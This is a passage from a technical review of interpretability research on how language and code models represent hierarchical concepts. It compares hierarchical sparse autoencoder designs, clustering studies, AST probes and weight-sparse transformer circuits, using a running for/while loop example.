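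Nava and Wyart tested their predictions on many small trees of nouns, using word2vec vectors and the vectors that Gemma 2B, an open Google model, uses to score each possible next token. In both cases, the main patterns matched the predicted ones substantially better than with the words shuffled. They also ran Park and colleagues' perpendicularity test on Gemma's vectors and on artificial vectors computed from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. Both sets nearly met the condition, while children paired with the wrong parents did not.

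Hierarchical geometry is therefore poor evidence for a special mechanism that handles hierarchies. It does reflect something the model has learned, since it matches real relations between concepts, but a model could learn it from word statistics without using "loop" as a category. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry does not arise because it is useful. That seems too strong for language models, because their theory doesn't cover how transformers train, and a model could still use a structure that first arose from statistics.

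It is also unclear how well the theory applies to code. Every Python `for` loop contains the word `in` but may have no `while` nearby, so co-occurrence might place `for` closer to its own parts than to its sibling `while`. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings, and `for` is both a keyword and a common English word. The vectors they studied are the same in every context, so they can't distinguish the two uses.

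### Clusters of latents, neurons and tokens

Clustering algorithms group similar items, and they return groups whether or not the data contain any. K-means divides any set of points into as many clusters as the researcher asks for. Agglomerative clustering starts with each point on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, so even a thousand random points end up in a tree. The tree is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if it matches something that the algorithm didn't use or impose.

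Some trees are built from written descriptions of latents rather than from activations. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) organise 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model. They had another language model describe each latent from 16 examples, then converted the descriptions into vectors and arranged these in a map with several levels. One group, which they labelled "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", contains a latent for type declarations in C++ along with latents for arrows and bullet points. The map is meant for browsing and may work well for that. But shuffling the latents' directions would leave it unchanged, so its hierarchy comes from the descriptions and the mapping procedure.

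Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) provide a better check in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then clustered the latents by how strongly their firing was correlated across blocks. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. They call the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers, while the code and mathematics lobe stayed largely intact.

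The lobes matched the latents' directions, even though the clustering did not use those directions. A simple classifier predicted a latent's lobe from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Clusters that Li and colleagues built from directions alone also agreed with the lobes more than shuffled ones did, by 954 standard deviations. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried.

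This is good evidence that the grouping is present in the dictionary and not just an artefact of the clustering, although the researchers chose the number of lobes. It isn't evidence of a hierarchy in which one concept is a kind of another, because a lobe is a subject area, and its latents need not share a parent latent for "code". Imports and loops can be grouped because they appear in the same block of 256 tokens, much as cows and fields appear in the same image.

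Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, report a split within programming. They cluster neurons from all layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Their algorithm assigns every neuron and every input text to exactly one of K modules. It searches for modules of similar size whose neurons respond strongly to the texts in the same module. They label each module using a language model's summaries of texts that activate it strongly.

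With ten modules, one is "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, more specialised modules replace it, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions.

However, asking for twenty modules instead of ten forces at least one module to split, and the preference for similar sizes makes a large module likely to be split. The fact that the new modules are still about programming is more informative, because the method doesn't require the twenty modules to fit inside the ten. But the evidence for nesting consists of plots and labels. A direct measure would be the share of each small module's neurons that come from the large one. If the two divisions were unrelated and the ten modules were equal in size, that share would be about 10%.

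Yu and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify a text's category, such as coding or mathematics, from how strongly the text activated each module. For this model, one classifier was right 74% of the time with ten modules, 82% with fifteen and 81% with twenty. With twenty modules from ordinary K-means, accuracy was 79%. The modules clearly contain information about subject matter, but going from fifteen to twenty did not improve classification into these broad categories. The programming module may well have split because of the procedure.

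Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, clustered the activations of code models without an autoencoder. They ran 30,000 code snippets through CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and used K-means to divide the token activations at each layer into 350 clusters. They picked this number by hand after a standard method gave no clear result. They also left out very common tokens, such as `int` and the semicolon, because these tended to form large, uninformative clusters.

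They then labelled the clusters at three levels. Lexical clusters, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, share a spelling pattern. Syntactic clusters, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, share a label from a parser. Semantic clusters, such as the mathematical operations `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, share a purpose. Language models wrote the semantic labels, guided by examples from human annotators, and the researchers condensed 1,724 raw labels into 43.

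In CodeBERT's final layer, before any training for a specific task, 328 of the 350 clusters had at least 90% of their tokens under the same parser label. These clusters covered only 36 labels, an average of about nine clusters per label. One could build a hierarchy by making each parser label the parent of its clusters, but those parents would come from the grammar rather than the model.

The mix of levels changes with depth. Spelling patterns are most pronounced in the lower layers. Agreement with the parser is highest in the early and middle layers, then levels off or declines, and the general decline appears in all three models. Sharma and colleagues describe spelling patterns in deeper layers as nested within syntactic structure, for example when a cluster contains variable names with the same ending. However, K-means produces flat clusters, so their three levels are categories of label,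 with no parent-child links between clusters. The researchers also tried agglomerative clustering, which would have produced a tree, but its computational demands limited them to small subsets of the data.

The clusters seem to depend on what the model has learned. When Sharma and colleagues trained CodeBERT further to label syntax, the number of distinct parser labels rose from 36 to 55. The number fell to 21 when they instead trained it to recognise programming languages, but those labels came from six languages, so the comparison is less direct.

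To measure stability, they edited programs without changing what the programs do and compared the clusters before and after. Their Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two clusters share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.288, which corresponds to two clusters of 100 tokens with 83 in common. Renaming identifiers gave about 0.33, and structural changes gave up to 0.47, of which reordering statements was the most disruptive. The clusters are fairly stable, but they depend on more than what the code does, since renaming identifiers changed them.

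Sharma and colleagues also asked whether the clusters help people understand a model's predictions. They had CodeBERT identify the programming language of a snippet, then used a standard attribution method to find the token that contributed most to its answer. If that token is `<`, it could be a comparison, a bracket around a type or the start of a PHP block, and the other tokens in its cluster can help show which. Three researchers judged that the token alone explained the prediction in 24.3% of cases and that the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. The three also saw a language model's written explanation of each cluster, so some of this benefit may come from the explanation rather than the cluster.

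## Autoencoders trained to keep general and specific features

An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose its "loop" latent because merging "loop" with its children lowers the training loss. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by changing the loss or how latents are selected, so that "loop" and "for loop" can both fire on the same token.

The papers compare their designs with ordinary flat autoencoders, which have no built-in order or links among their latents. Most comparisons measure explained variance, absorption and interpretability. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Absorption is usually measured with the first-letter spelling test of Chanin and colleagues. For interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

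### Making the first latents work alone

The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and so do several longer prefixes of the dictionary. If M is the set of prefix sizes, the loss is

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over every m in M

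where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. (A small extra term revives latents that never fire.) The first latents therefore affect every term of the sum, while the last ones affect only the term for the full dictionary.

In the loop example, 70% of loops again have the activation ℓ + f and the rest have ℓ + w. Suppose the first prefix has room for one latent and the full dictionary has room for three. Each activation has a squared length of 2, so the first prefix has an error of 2 on any loop where its latent is inactive. Later latents can't reduce this error, whereas in a flat autoencoder another latent could make up for the inactive one.

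| First latent | Fires on | Error on for loops | Error on while loops | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loop", after absorption | while loops | 2 | 1 | 1.70 |
| "loop" | all loops | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "loop and for" | for loops | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Best single direction | all loops | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.39 |

The best first latent fires on every loop, so the loss favours a latent that is general in that sense. But its direction is about 39 degrees away from ℓ, mostly towards f. This is an example of hedging, which occurs in narrow dictionaries, including short prefixes. The angle shrinks as the number of kinds of loop grows, to about 18 degrees with ten equally common kinds. The loss therefore preserves the set of inputs on which a general latent fires better than it preserves the latent's direction.

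The tilt also affects the child latents. After the tilted latent has fired, what remains of the activation on `for` loops points in exactly the opposite direction to what remains on `while` loops. The two later latents that supply these remainders would also point in opposite directions, even though f and w are perpendicular.

Matryoshka autoencoders have had mixed results on artificial data. Bussmann and colleagues generated activations from a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. A flat autoencoder absorbed the parent features, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features with only small errors. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) adapted this test in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, and their Matryoshka autoencoders avoided absorption in only some runs. In those runs, the autoencoders gave sibling features negatively correlated directions, much as in the loop example. Costa and colleagues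 trained for 15,000 steps and Bussmann and colleagues for 40,000, which may explain part of the difference.

The main test on a language model used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

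| | Flat | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka latents were about as interpretable as those of a flat autoencoder. A second autoencoder trained on the latents' directions explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for the flat autoencoder's latents, so the Matryoshka latents shared less content with each other. The Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer to train than the flat one.

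How much absorption decreases depends on the weight given to the short prefixes. When the researchers weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, the reconstructions worked about as well as a flat autoencoder's when fed back into the language model, but absorption increased. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. With ten prefixes, absorption decreased slightly, but reconstruction and interpretability got worse. Researchers therefore partly choose the balance between general and specific latents.

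A Matryoshka dictionary also doesn't specify which latents are parents of which. A latent in the first prefix is likely to be general, but its links to later latents have to be inferred from co-activation, which has the problems described in the previous section. When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents from dictionaries of different sizes, many latents had several possible parents, and the researchers kept only the most similar parent to make the picture readable.

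In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren order the latents through the sparsity penalty instead. They divide the dictionary into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption than with a uniform penalty, with the same reconstruction quality.

It isn't obvious why this should work. Suppose the penalty adds up latent strengths, as L1 does, and "loop" is in a group with weight 1 and "for" in a group with weight 0.5. If both fire at strength 1, the penalty is 1.5, but a merged latent with strength 1.41 in the lower-weight group has a penalty of only 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71. Merging would give a lower penalty with any choice of weights, so the improvement would have to come from something else, such as the limited number of latents in the lower-weight groups.

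### Children that can fire only with their parent

Another approach builds the parent-child relation into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* does this with a design called H-SAE, inspired by the geometry that Park and colleagues describe. It has a main dictionary of general latents, each with its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 specific ones. The small dictionaries are called experts, and the autoencoder runs an expert only when its general latent is active. The reconstruction is

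x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ Sⱼ(Vⱼ x) )

where the sum runs over the 32 strongest general latents. The first term is the contribution of general latent j, with strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ. For the second term, Vⱼ maps the activation into a small space of four or eight dimensions, Sⱼ picks the one specific latent that fits best, and Uⱼ maps the result back.

On a for loop, the general latent "loop" contributes ℓ and its expert contributes f. Only general latents count toward the limit of 32, so adding "for" doesn't use up a place. Merging "loop" and "for" into one general latent would therefore save nothing, whereas in a flat dictionary it would save an active unit.

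The general latents could still end up only switching on their experts, with directions that mean little. To discourage this, the loss includes the reconstruction error from using the general latents alone, multiplied by 0.1. This term serves the same purpose as the loss on a short prefix in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

The design was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as the model processed Wikipedia articles. The paper reports better reconstruction than flat dictionaries with the same number of top-level latents, and says that one version matched a flat dictionary that needed four times as much computation. Absorption was lower and grew more slowly as the dictionary got wider. However, an H-SAE that uses 32 general latents on a token can use up to 64 latents in total, so part of the gain in reconstruction may come from using more latents.

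One test looked for duplicate latents that represent the same thing in different languages. The researchers had 1,000 English passages translated into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets for the H-SAE, compared with 9.8 for the flat dictionary. The H-SAE thus shares somewhat more latents across languages, but about half still differ. A similar test could compare a loop in Python with the same loop in Java.

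The child latents in an expert also aren't always kinds of their parent. One general latent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. But a latent for airports has children for American airports, the size of an airport and the token "airport" itself, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford, which is a place within the area. The design guarantees that a child fires only with its parent, but as the earlier `break` example showed, a child can do this without being a more specific version of the parent.

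*Tree SAE* tries to deal with this problem by defining parents and children more strictly. It keeps the usual co-activation requirement and adds a second one, that both latents help reconstruct the child's concept:

S = min( d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent )

d\* is the true direction of the child's concept, which the researchers estimate with a probe for the child. A high score means both latents point substantially along d\*. For a for loop, d\* is (ℓ + f)/√2, so a parent with direction ℓ and a child with direction f both score 0.71. An unrelated latent that fires on every for loop would score close to 0.

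The paper shows the need for the second requirement most clearly with a latent that fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. It fired so often that it had perfect co-activation scores with many specific latents, but it scored low on the second requirement because its direction had little to do with their concepts. The co-activation requirement is meant to rule out cases like a latent for number prefixes such as "mon" and "poly", which pointed more closely along the probe for "Monday" than the correct parent did, apparently because of the shared letters.

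The `break` example would probably still satisfy the stricter rule. If a latent for being inside a loop fires on every `break`, then both the activation there and any good probe for `break` contain the latent's direction, so the latent meets both requirements.

The autoencoder directly enforces only the co-activation requirement. It arranges its latents in two or four layers (separate from the language model's layers) and assigns each latent to a parent in an earlier layer, or to an imaginary root that is always active. When a parent is inactive, the autoencoder sets its children's activations to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first layer, the first two layers and so on, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. The paper argues mathematically that this loss and the zeroing rule together encourage parents to point along their children's concepts. It calls this a guarantee,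 but the argument relies on approximations, and the trained trees still contain parent-child pairs that fail the second requirement.

In this arrangement, a child can't replace its own parent, because "for" can fire only when "loop" does. But a merged "loop and for" latent could still form elsewhere in the tree, for example directly under the root, and stop "loop" from firing on for loops. The same is true of H-SAE, where the merged latent could be another general one.

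A rigid tree also wastes latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. The training procedure therefore periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with a high accumulated error. Without these moves, 8% of the latents in one layer of a four-layer tree were unused at the end of one run, compared with almost none with them. The paper still lists a high number of unused latents as a weakness of the design.

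The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 24,576 latents and 500 million tokens from The Pile. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both flat and Matryoshka autoencoders. They had less absorption than flat autoencoders and about the same absorption and interpretability as Matryoshka ones. To count parent-child pairs, the researchers sampled 100 possible parents from each dictionary and checked whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs, even when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and looked for pairs by co-activation.

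The autoencoder was designed around this definition, so its success on the measure is not surprising. The more useful result is that the hierarchy improved without worsening reconstruction or interpretability. However, the main comparison covers only one layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

### Learning the links during training

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, make use of feature splitting. Their design, HSAE (distinct from H-SAE), trains four autoencoders of increasing size at the same time. Each reconstructs the whole activation on its own, so a "loop" latent can remain in a smaller dictionary even if it has split in a larger one.

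The method links each latent to the most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary, and updates these links every 5,000 training steps. Latents in the bottom 20% for similarity get no parent. In between updates, two mechanisms pull parents and children together:

- An extra loss term compares the parent's contribution to the reconstruction with the sum of its children's contributions, and penalises the squared difference.
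- In 5% of cases, chosen at random, the autoencoder replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children.

In the loop example, the parent contributes ℓ, and a "for loop" child in the larger dictionary contributes ℓ + f. The extra loss on a for loop is ‖ℓ − (ℓ + f)‖² = 1. If the parent does not fire, the loss rises to ‖ℓ + f‖² = 2, so the term favours the parent firing with its child. But the loss stays above zero whenever the child adds something of its own, so the term also penalises the child for being specific. Luo and colleagues gave the term a small weight of 0.01 and found that too large a weight damages reconstruction.

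They tested the method on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. About 50 latents in each dictionary were active per token. For comparison, they trained four flat autoencoders separately, then linked their latents using the same similarity rule.

| | Flat | HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, largest dictionary | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Absorption, largest dictionary | 0.156 | 0.078 |
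| Absorption, smallest dictionary | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Interpretability score, largest dictionary | 0.861 | 0.869 |
| How often the parent fires, given the child | 66% | 77% |
| How often the child fires, given the parent | 34% | 43% |

In the largest dictionary, HSAE had half as much absorption as the flat version, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In the smallest, it had slightly more, but the amount was small in both versions. The halving can't be compared directly with the Matryoshka result because the dictionary sizes and training set-ups differ.

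The links are weaker than the word "parent" suggests. On average, the parent did not fire on 23% of the tokens where its child fired, so the average pair would fall below the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues used. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the parent fired only 35% of the time, compared with 31% for the flat version. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs remain misaligned, and say it is unclear whether this is because of their method or because some activations have no hierarchical structure.

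Some of the improvement in co-activation follows from the training itself, since the extra loss rewards parents for firing with their children. Luo and colleagues therefore also used a language model to judge, from examples of text for both latents in each of 5,000 pairs, whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. It classified more HSAE pairs this way than pairs of flat latents. This evidence is more independent, but many of the examples were those where each latent fired most strongly, so the model would have had little chance to detect cases where the child fired and the parent didn't.

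The ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, show that the extra loss matters much more than the random replacement. The researchers measured how far a parent's firing differed from the prediction that it fires whenever at least one of its children does. The mismatch was 21.3 with the full method, 22.2 without the replacement and 29.7 without the extra loss. It was also higher when they fixed the tree early in training (24.2) or forced every latent to have a parent (24.0). The last result suggests that some latents do not belong in a tree.

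### Choosing one latent at a time

Flat autoencoders compute the strengths of all latents in one step. Costa and colleagues replace this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation.
2. Find the latent whose direction best matches what remains.
3. Fire it at the strength that fits, and subtract its contribution.
4. Repeat until a set number of steps has passed or almost nothing remains.

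Suppose the dictionary has separate latents for "loop", "for" and "while", and the activation is ℓ + f, the sum of the "loop" and "for" directions. These two latents match the activation equally well, so the algorithm picks one and subtracts it. This leaves exactly the direction of the other, which it picks next. In general, the remainder is always perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so each new latent accounts for something the last one didn't. This suits a parent and child whose directions are perpendicular. Siblings can have overlapping directions because they don't need to fire together.

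Reconstruction never gets worse with more steps, and after training the user can choose how many latents to use. But the algorithm must compare the dictionary with the remainder at every step, whereas a flat encoder needs only one pass.

In the artificial test where Matryoshka had trouble, matching pursuit recovered all 20 concepts exactly when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3, but only partly when it was 0.6. At 0.9, it kept parents and children separate but lost the similarity between siblings. With the same number of active latents, it reconstructed the activations of four image models better than the other designs did.

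Results on language models are less encouraging. In the *Tree SAE* experiments on GPT-2 Small, matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction, but its latents were the least interpretable, and it had more absorption and splitting than even the flat autoencoder. The loop example suggests why. If the dictionary contains a merged "loop and for" latent, that latent matches ℓ + f with a strength of 1.41, compared with 1 for "loop" alone. The algorithm picks the strongest match, whether general or specific, so it picks the merged latent first and finishes in one step without firing "loop".

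This also makes co-activation a poor way to find its hierarchies. Grandien and colleagues got an empty graph from a design that works in this stepwise way, possibly because a specific latent chosen early leaves nothing for its parent to explain. Costa and colleagues say they wanted to test what an autoencoder could find if its design assumed this kind of structure, rather than build a better autoencoder for general use. They note that the assumption may fit other kinds of data badly.

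### The missing test on code

A limited search found no hierarchical autoencoder trained on a code model and compared with a taxonomy of programming concepts. Such a study may exist, but researchers have mainly used these designs to study ordinary text and images. The trees in *From Atoms to Trees* are about science, time, finance and writing, and one in *Tree SAE* separates out company names. H-SAE was trained on Wikipedia, which contains little code. The Matryoshka and Tree SAE dictionaries were trained on the Pile, which includes code from GitHub, so they may well contain programming latents, but neither paper describes a tree of them. Bussmann and colleagues included code among the subjects of a test that used a single latent to identify a category, but the test didn't involve parent and child latents.

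Among the published tests, those on board games are the closest substitute for tests on code, because a program can compute the correct labels for a board position, as a parser can for code. Bussmann and colleagues tried Matryoshka autoencoders on models trained only on chess or Othello games, and measured how well the latents matched known features of the board. The Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other designs, and somewhat worse with 150 or more active latents. This is little evidence about hierarchy, because many of these features, such as which piece stands on which square, may have no more general parent feature that an autoencoder could lose. But it does show that the Matryoshka advantage on spelling doesn't automatically carry over to other domains with exact labels.

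Code would also test the assumptions that the designs make about how concepts fit together.

| Design | Source of the parent-child links | Can a child fire without its parent? | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Co-activation, after training | Yes | Any number |
| H-SAE | Built into the dictionary | No | One |
| Tree SAE | Assigned during training | No | One |
| HSAE | Similarity, updated during training | Yes | One or none |
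| Matching pursuit | Co-activation, after training | Yes | Any number |

Nested loops are a problem for H-SAE. A token in a for loop inside a while loop belongs to both kinds of loop, but each expert can contribute only one specific latent. The expert under "loop" would have to leave out either "for" or "while", and another part of the dictionary would have to supply it. The Tree SAE would avoid this problem because it allows several children of one parent to fire together. Its siblings overlapped on less than 3% of tokens in ordinary text, but they might overlap much more often in nested code.

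Temporal autoencoders aim to separate meaning that changes slowly over a text from syntax that changes from one word to the next. In code, this could help distinguish the purpose of a function, which stays the same over many lines, from the keywords and brackets within it. It would be less useful for separating "loop" from "for loop", because in a for loop both apply to the same stretch of code.

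A tree that allows each latent only one parent could be especially misleading when concepts combine. Suppose a dictionary has four specific latents, one each for Python for loops, Python while loops, Java for loops and Java while loops. It could group them by construct, under the parents "for loop" and "while loop", or by language, under "Python" and "Java". Both groupings describe the four latents equally well, but a strict tree can show only one. If training grouped them by language, the tree would contain no link between Python for loops and Java for loops, even if the model represented both with the same "for loop" direction.

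## Syntax: telling a construct from its keyword

When a code model responds to a for loop, it may be responding to the construct or only to the token `for`. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary code, because every for loop contains the keyword. They therefore look for structure that the tokens alone don't provide, or run the model on text where the keyword appears without the loop.

### Rebuilding the syntax tree with a probe

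Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to rebuild a program's whole AST from a model's activations. They first turned the tree into numbers by giving each pair of neighbouring tokens the height of the smallest part of the tree that contains both. For the two statements `best = item` and `break`, the numbers are 2, 1 and 3. The largest falls between `item` and `break`, where the first statement ends. Cutting the text there, then cutting each piece at its own largest number, recovers the tree's shape.

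The probe projects each token's activation onto a small subspace. It is trained to make the squared distances between neighbouring tokens rank in the same order as the heights. It also learns a vector for each label, such as "assignment", and assigns labels by comparing these vectors with the projected tokens and the differences between those tokens.

The researchers scored the rebuilt trees with F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. A node is correct only if it has the right label and covers exactly the right tokens.

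| Activations from | F1 on Python |
|---|---|
| Token vectors, before any layer | 0.36 |
| CodeBERT with random weights in its layers | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 |

The first two rows show how well the probe does with the tokens alone. Trained models do much better, and results are best in their middle layers, using a subspace of 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions. However, RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, achieves about four fifths of the gain over bare token vectors. Much of what the probe recovers therefore doesn't require training on code.

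Even a perfectly rebuilt tree would only show how constructs are nested, not which constructs are kinds of others. A probe can also succeed without the model using the information it recovers.

### Models with few connections

To make a model's computations easier to follow, OpenAI researchers trained transformers for Python code in which nearly all the weights are zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

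The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These units and the connections between them are called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

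1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote, and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. The copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, this circuit does the task without the rest of the model, and deleting only its few connections makes the model fail at it.

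This is a small kind-of hierarchy. If q is the shared "quote" signal and t is the signal for its type, a double quote is q + t and a single quote is q − t. The connections show that the model uses the general concept in its own right, because the attention head uses q to determine where to attend and t to determine what to copy. In the earlier loop example, the activations alone couldn't show this. But the parent concept here covers only two kinds of token, so it is much narrower than a concept like "loop".

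Gao and colleagues found a channel in another model that covers a broader category. It is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. They trained maps between this model's activations and those of an ordinary model, then changed the channel on a line that read `return True`. The ordinary model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in a similar experiment with quotes. The channel groups loops with conditionals and error handlers, so if it corresponds to a concept, that concept is closer to "line that opens a block" than to "loop".

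A third circuit does not distinguish structure from tokens very well. It must close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. A flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two in 20 tokens has an average of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But an unmatched open bracket in a comment would raise the flat list's average to about 0.09, above the threshold, and stretching the nested list to 60 tokens would lower its average to 0.03, below it.

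Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, and the model made both. Its measure of nesting depth therefore depends partly on how many bracket characters it has seen, including those in comments. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less computation and approximates each weight matrix of an already trained model as a product of two sparse matrices.

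### Testing constructs against bare keywords

Most of the 20 tasks involve one or two constructs. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam covers far more of Python's syntax, with 43 types of AST node and 63 builtins, such as `int`, `print` and `ValueError`. Wilam studies the model with the bracket-counting circuit, as confirmed by *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, OpenAI's page for the model's weights.

The procedure has six steps.

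1. **Write prompts.** A program generates Python snippets that each combine one node type with one builtin, for instance a for loop over a `range`. Each pair has 50 versions, with different variable names and surrounding code. In total there are 63,800 prompts.
2. **Record activations.** Wilam reads the output of the MLP block in each of the eight layers, at the last token only. The output has 2,048 entries, which Wilam calls neurons, although they are not the units inside the block.
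3. **Apply thresholds.** A neuron counts as active for a pair if its absolute value exceeds a threshold ε in at least a share C of the 50 versions. Wilam tries three values of each, from 0.001 to 0.5 for ε and from 20% to 80% for C.
4. **Intersect.** For the `For` node, only the neurons that are active with every builtin remain. This should remove responses to `range` or `list` and leave those to the loop.
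5. **Run checker prompts.** These contain the keyword without the construct. For `break`, the keyword appears in a string, a comment, an identifier such as `breakdown_count`, a dictionary key or a printed message. The same thresholds give a second set of neurons.
6. **Compare.** If A is the set for the construct and B the set for the checker prompts, the concept fraction is the share of A that is not in B.

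Only 24 of the node types and 34 of the builtins have a keyword to test. Assignments and comparisons, for example, have none. The table shows the average concept fraction in each layer, rounded to the nearest percent, with ε at 0.001 and C at 80%. Wilam numbers the layers from 0.

| Group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import`, `ImportFrom`, `Break`, `Continue`, `Pass`, `Assert` | 8 | 0 | 5 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 23 | 18 |
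| The other 18 node types with keywords | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Builtins | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

In layer 1, almost every neuron that responds to a construct also responds to its bare keyword. The two responses separate most clearly in the later layers, and much more for the six short statements than for constructs like loops. They hardly separate for builtins, which makes sense because the word `print` nearly always means the function.

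### What the neuron counts support

Wilam found no empty intersections and concludes from this that the model has dedicated circuitry for every construct, but this is weak evidence. Random sets of neurons would have an empty intersection, but a neuron that is active on all code would survive every intersection without representing any construct. The comparison with checker prompts is more informative.

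Wilam also gives the number of pairs as 43 × 63 = 1,276, but the product is 2,709. At 50 prompts per pair, the 63,800 prompts do correspond to 1,276 pairs, so the prompts cover less than half of the possible combinations, or about 30 builtins per node type on average. The paper doesn't identify the missing pairs. They could affect the results because intersecting fewer sets tends to leave more neurons, so a node type with fewer builtins might have a larger set for that reason alone.

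In the paper, concept-only neurons make up 62.5% of the circuits for the six short statements. This is 10 of 16 neurons, summed over all six constructs, at one layer and with the strictest thresholds. For the other 18 node types with keywords, it is 32 of 55, and the circuits average about three neurons per construct. Averaged over layers, the concept fraction is much smaller, between 1.6% and 9.9% for node types and between 0.3% and 2.4% for builtins, depending on the thresholds. Node types have a higher fraction than builtins in all nine settings.

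A "concept-only" neuron can also respond to the keyword. With C at 80%, a neuron that is active on 75% of the checker prompts isn't in the checker set, so it can still count as concept-only.

It also doesn't mean that the neuron responds to the construct itself, since the two kinds of prompt may differ in other ways. Every prompt for `Break` has to contain a loop, while the published checker examples for `break` are single lines without one. A neuron that responds to being inside a loop could therefore be mistaken for a `Break` neuron. Checker prompts with the word "break" in a comment inside a loop would rule this out.

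### The cluster of six statements

When Wilam clustered the constructs by their concept-only neurons, the six short statements formed one group. These statements do different things, such as importing a module or leaving a loop, so Wilam proposes that the model groups them because each is a single statement with no nested body. On this view, the model organises syntax by computational structure rather than meaning.

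The group is less cohesive than this suggests. In layer 3, the six form a single cluster when the procedure divides all the concepts into four clusters. In later layers, they remain closer to one another than to other concepts but split into at least two branches. This includes layer 5, where their concept fraction is highest.

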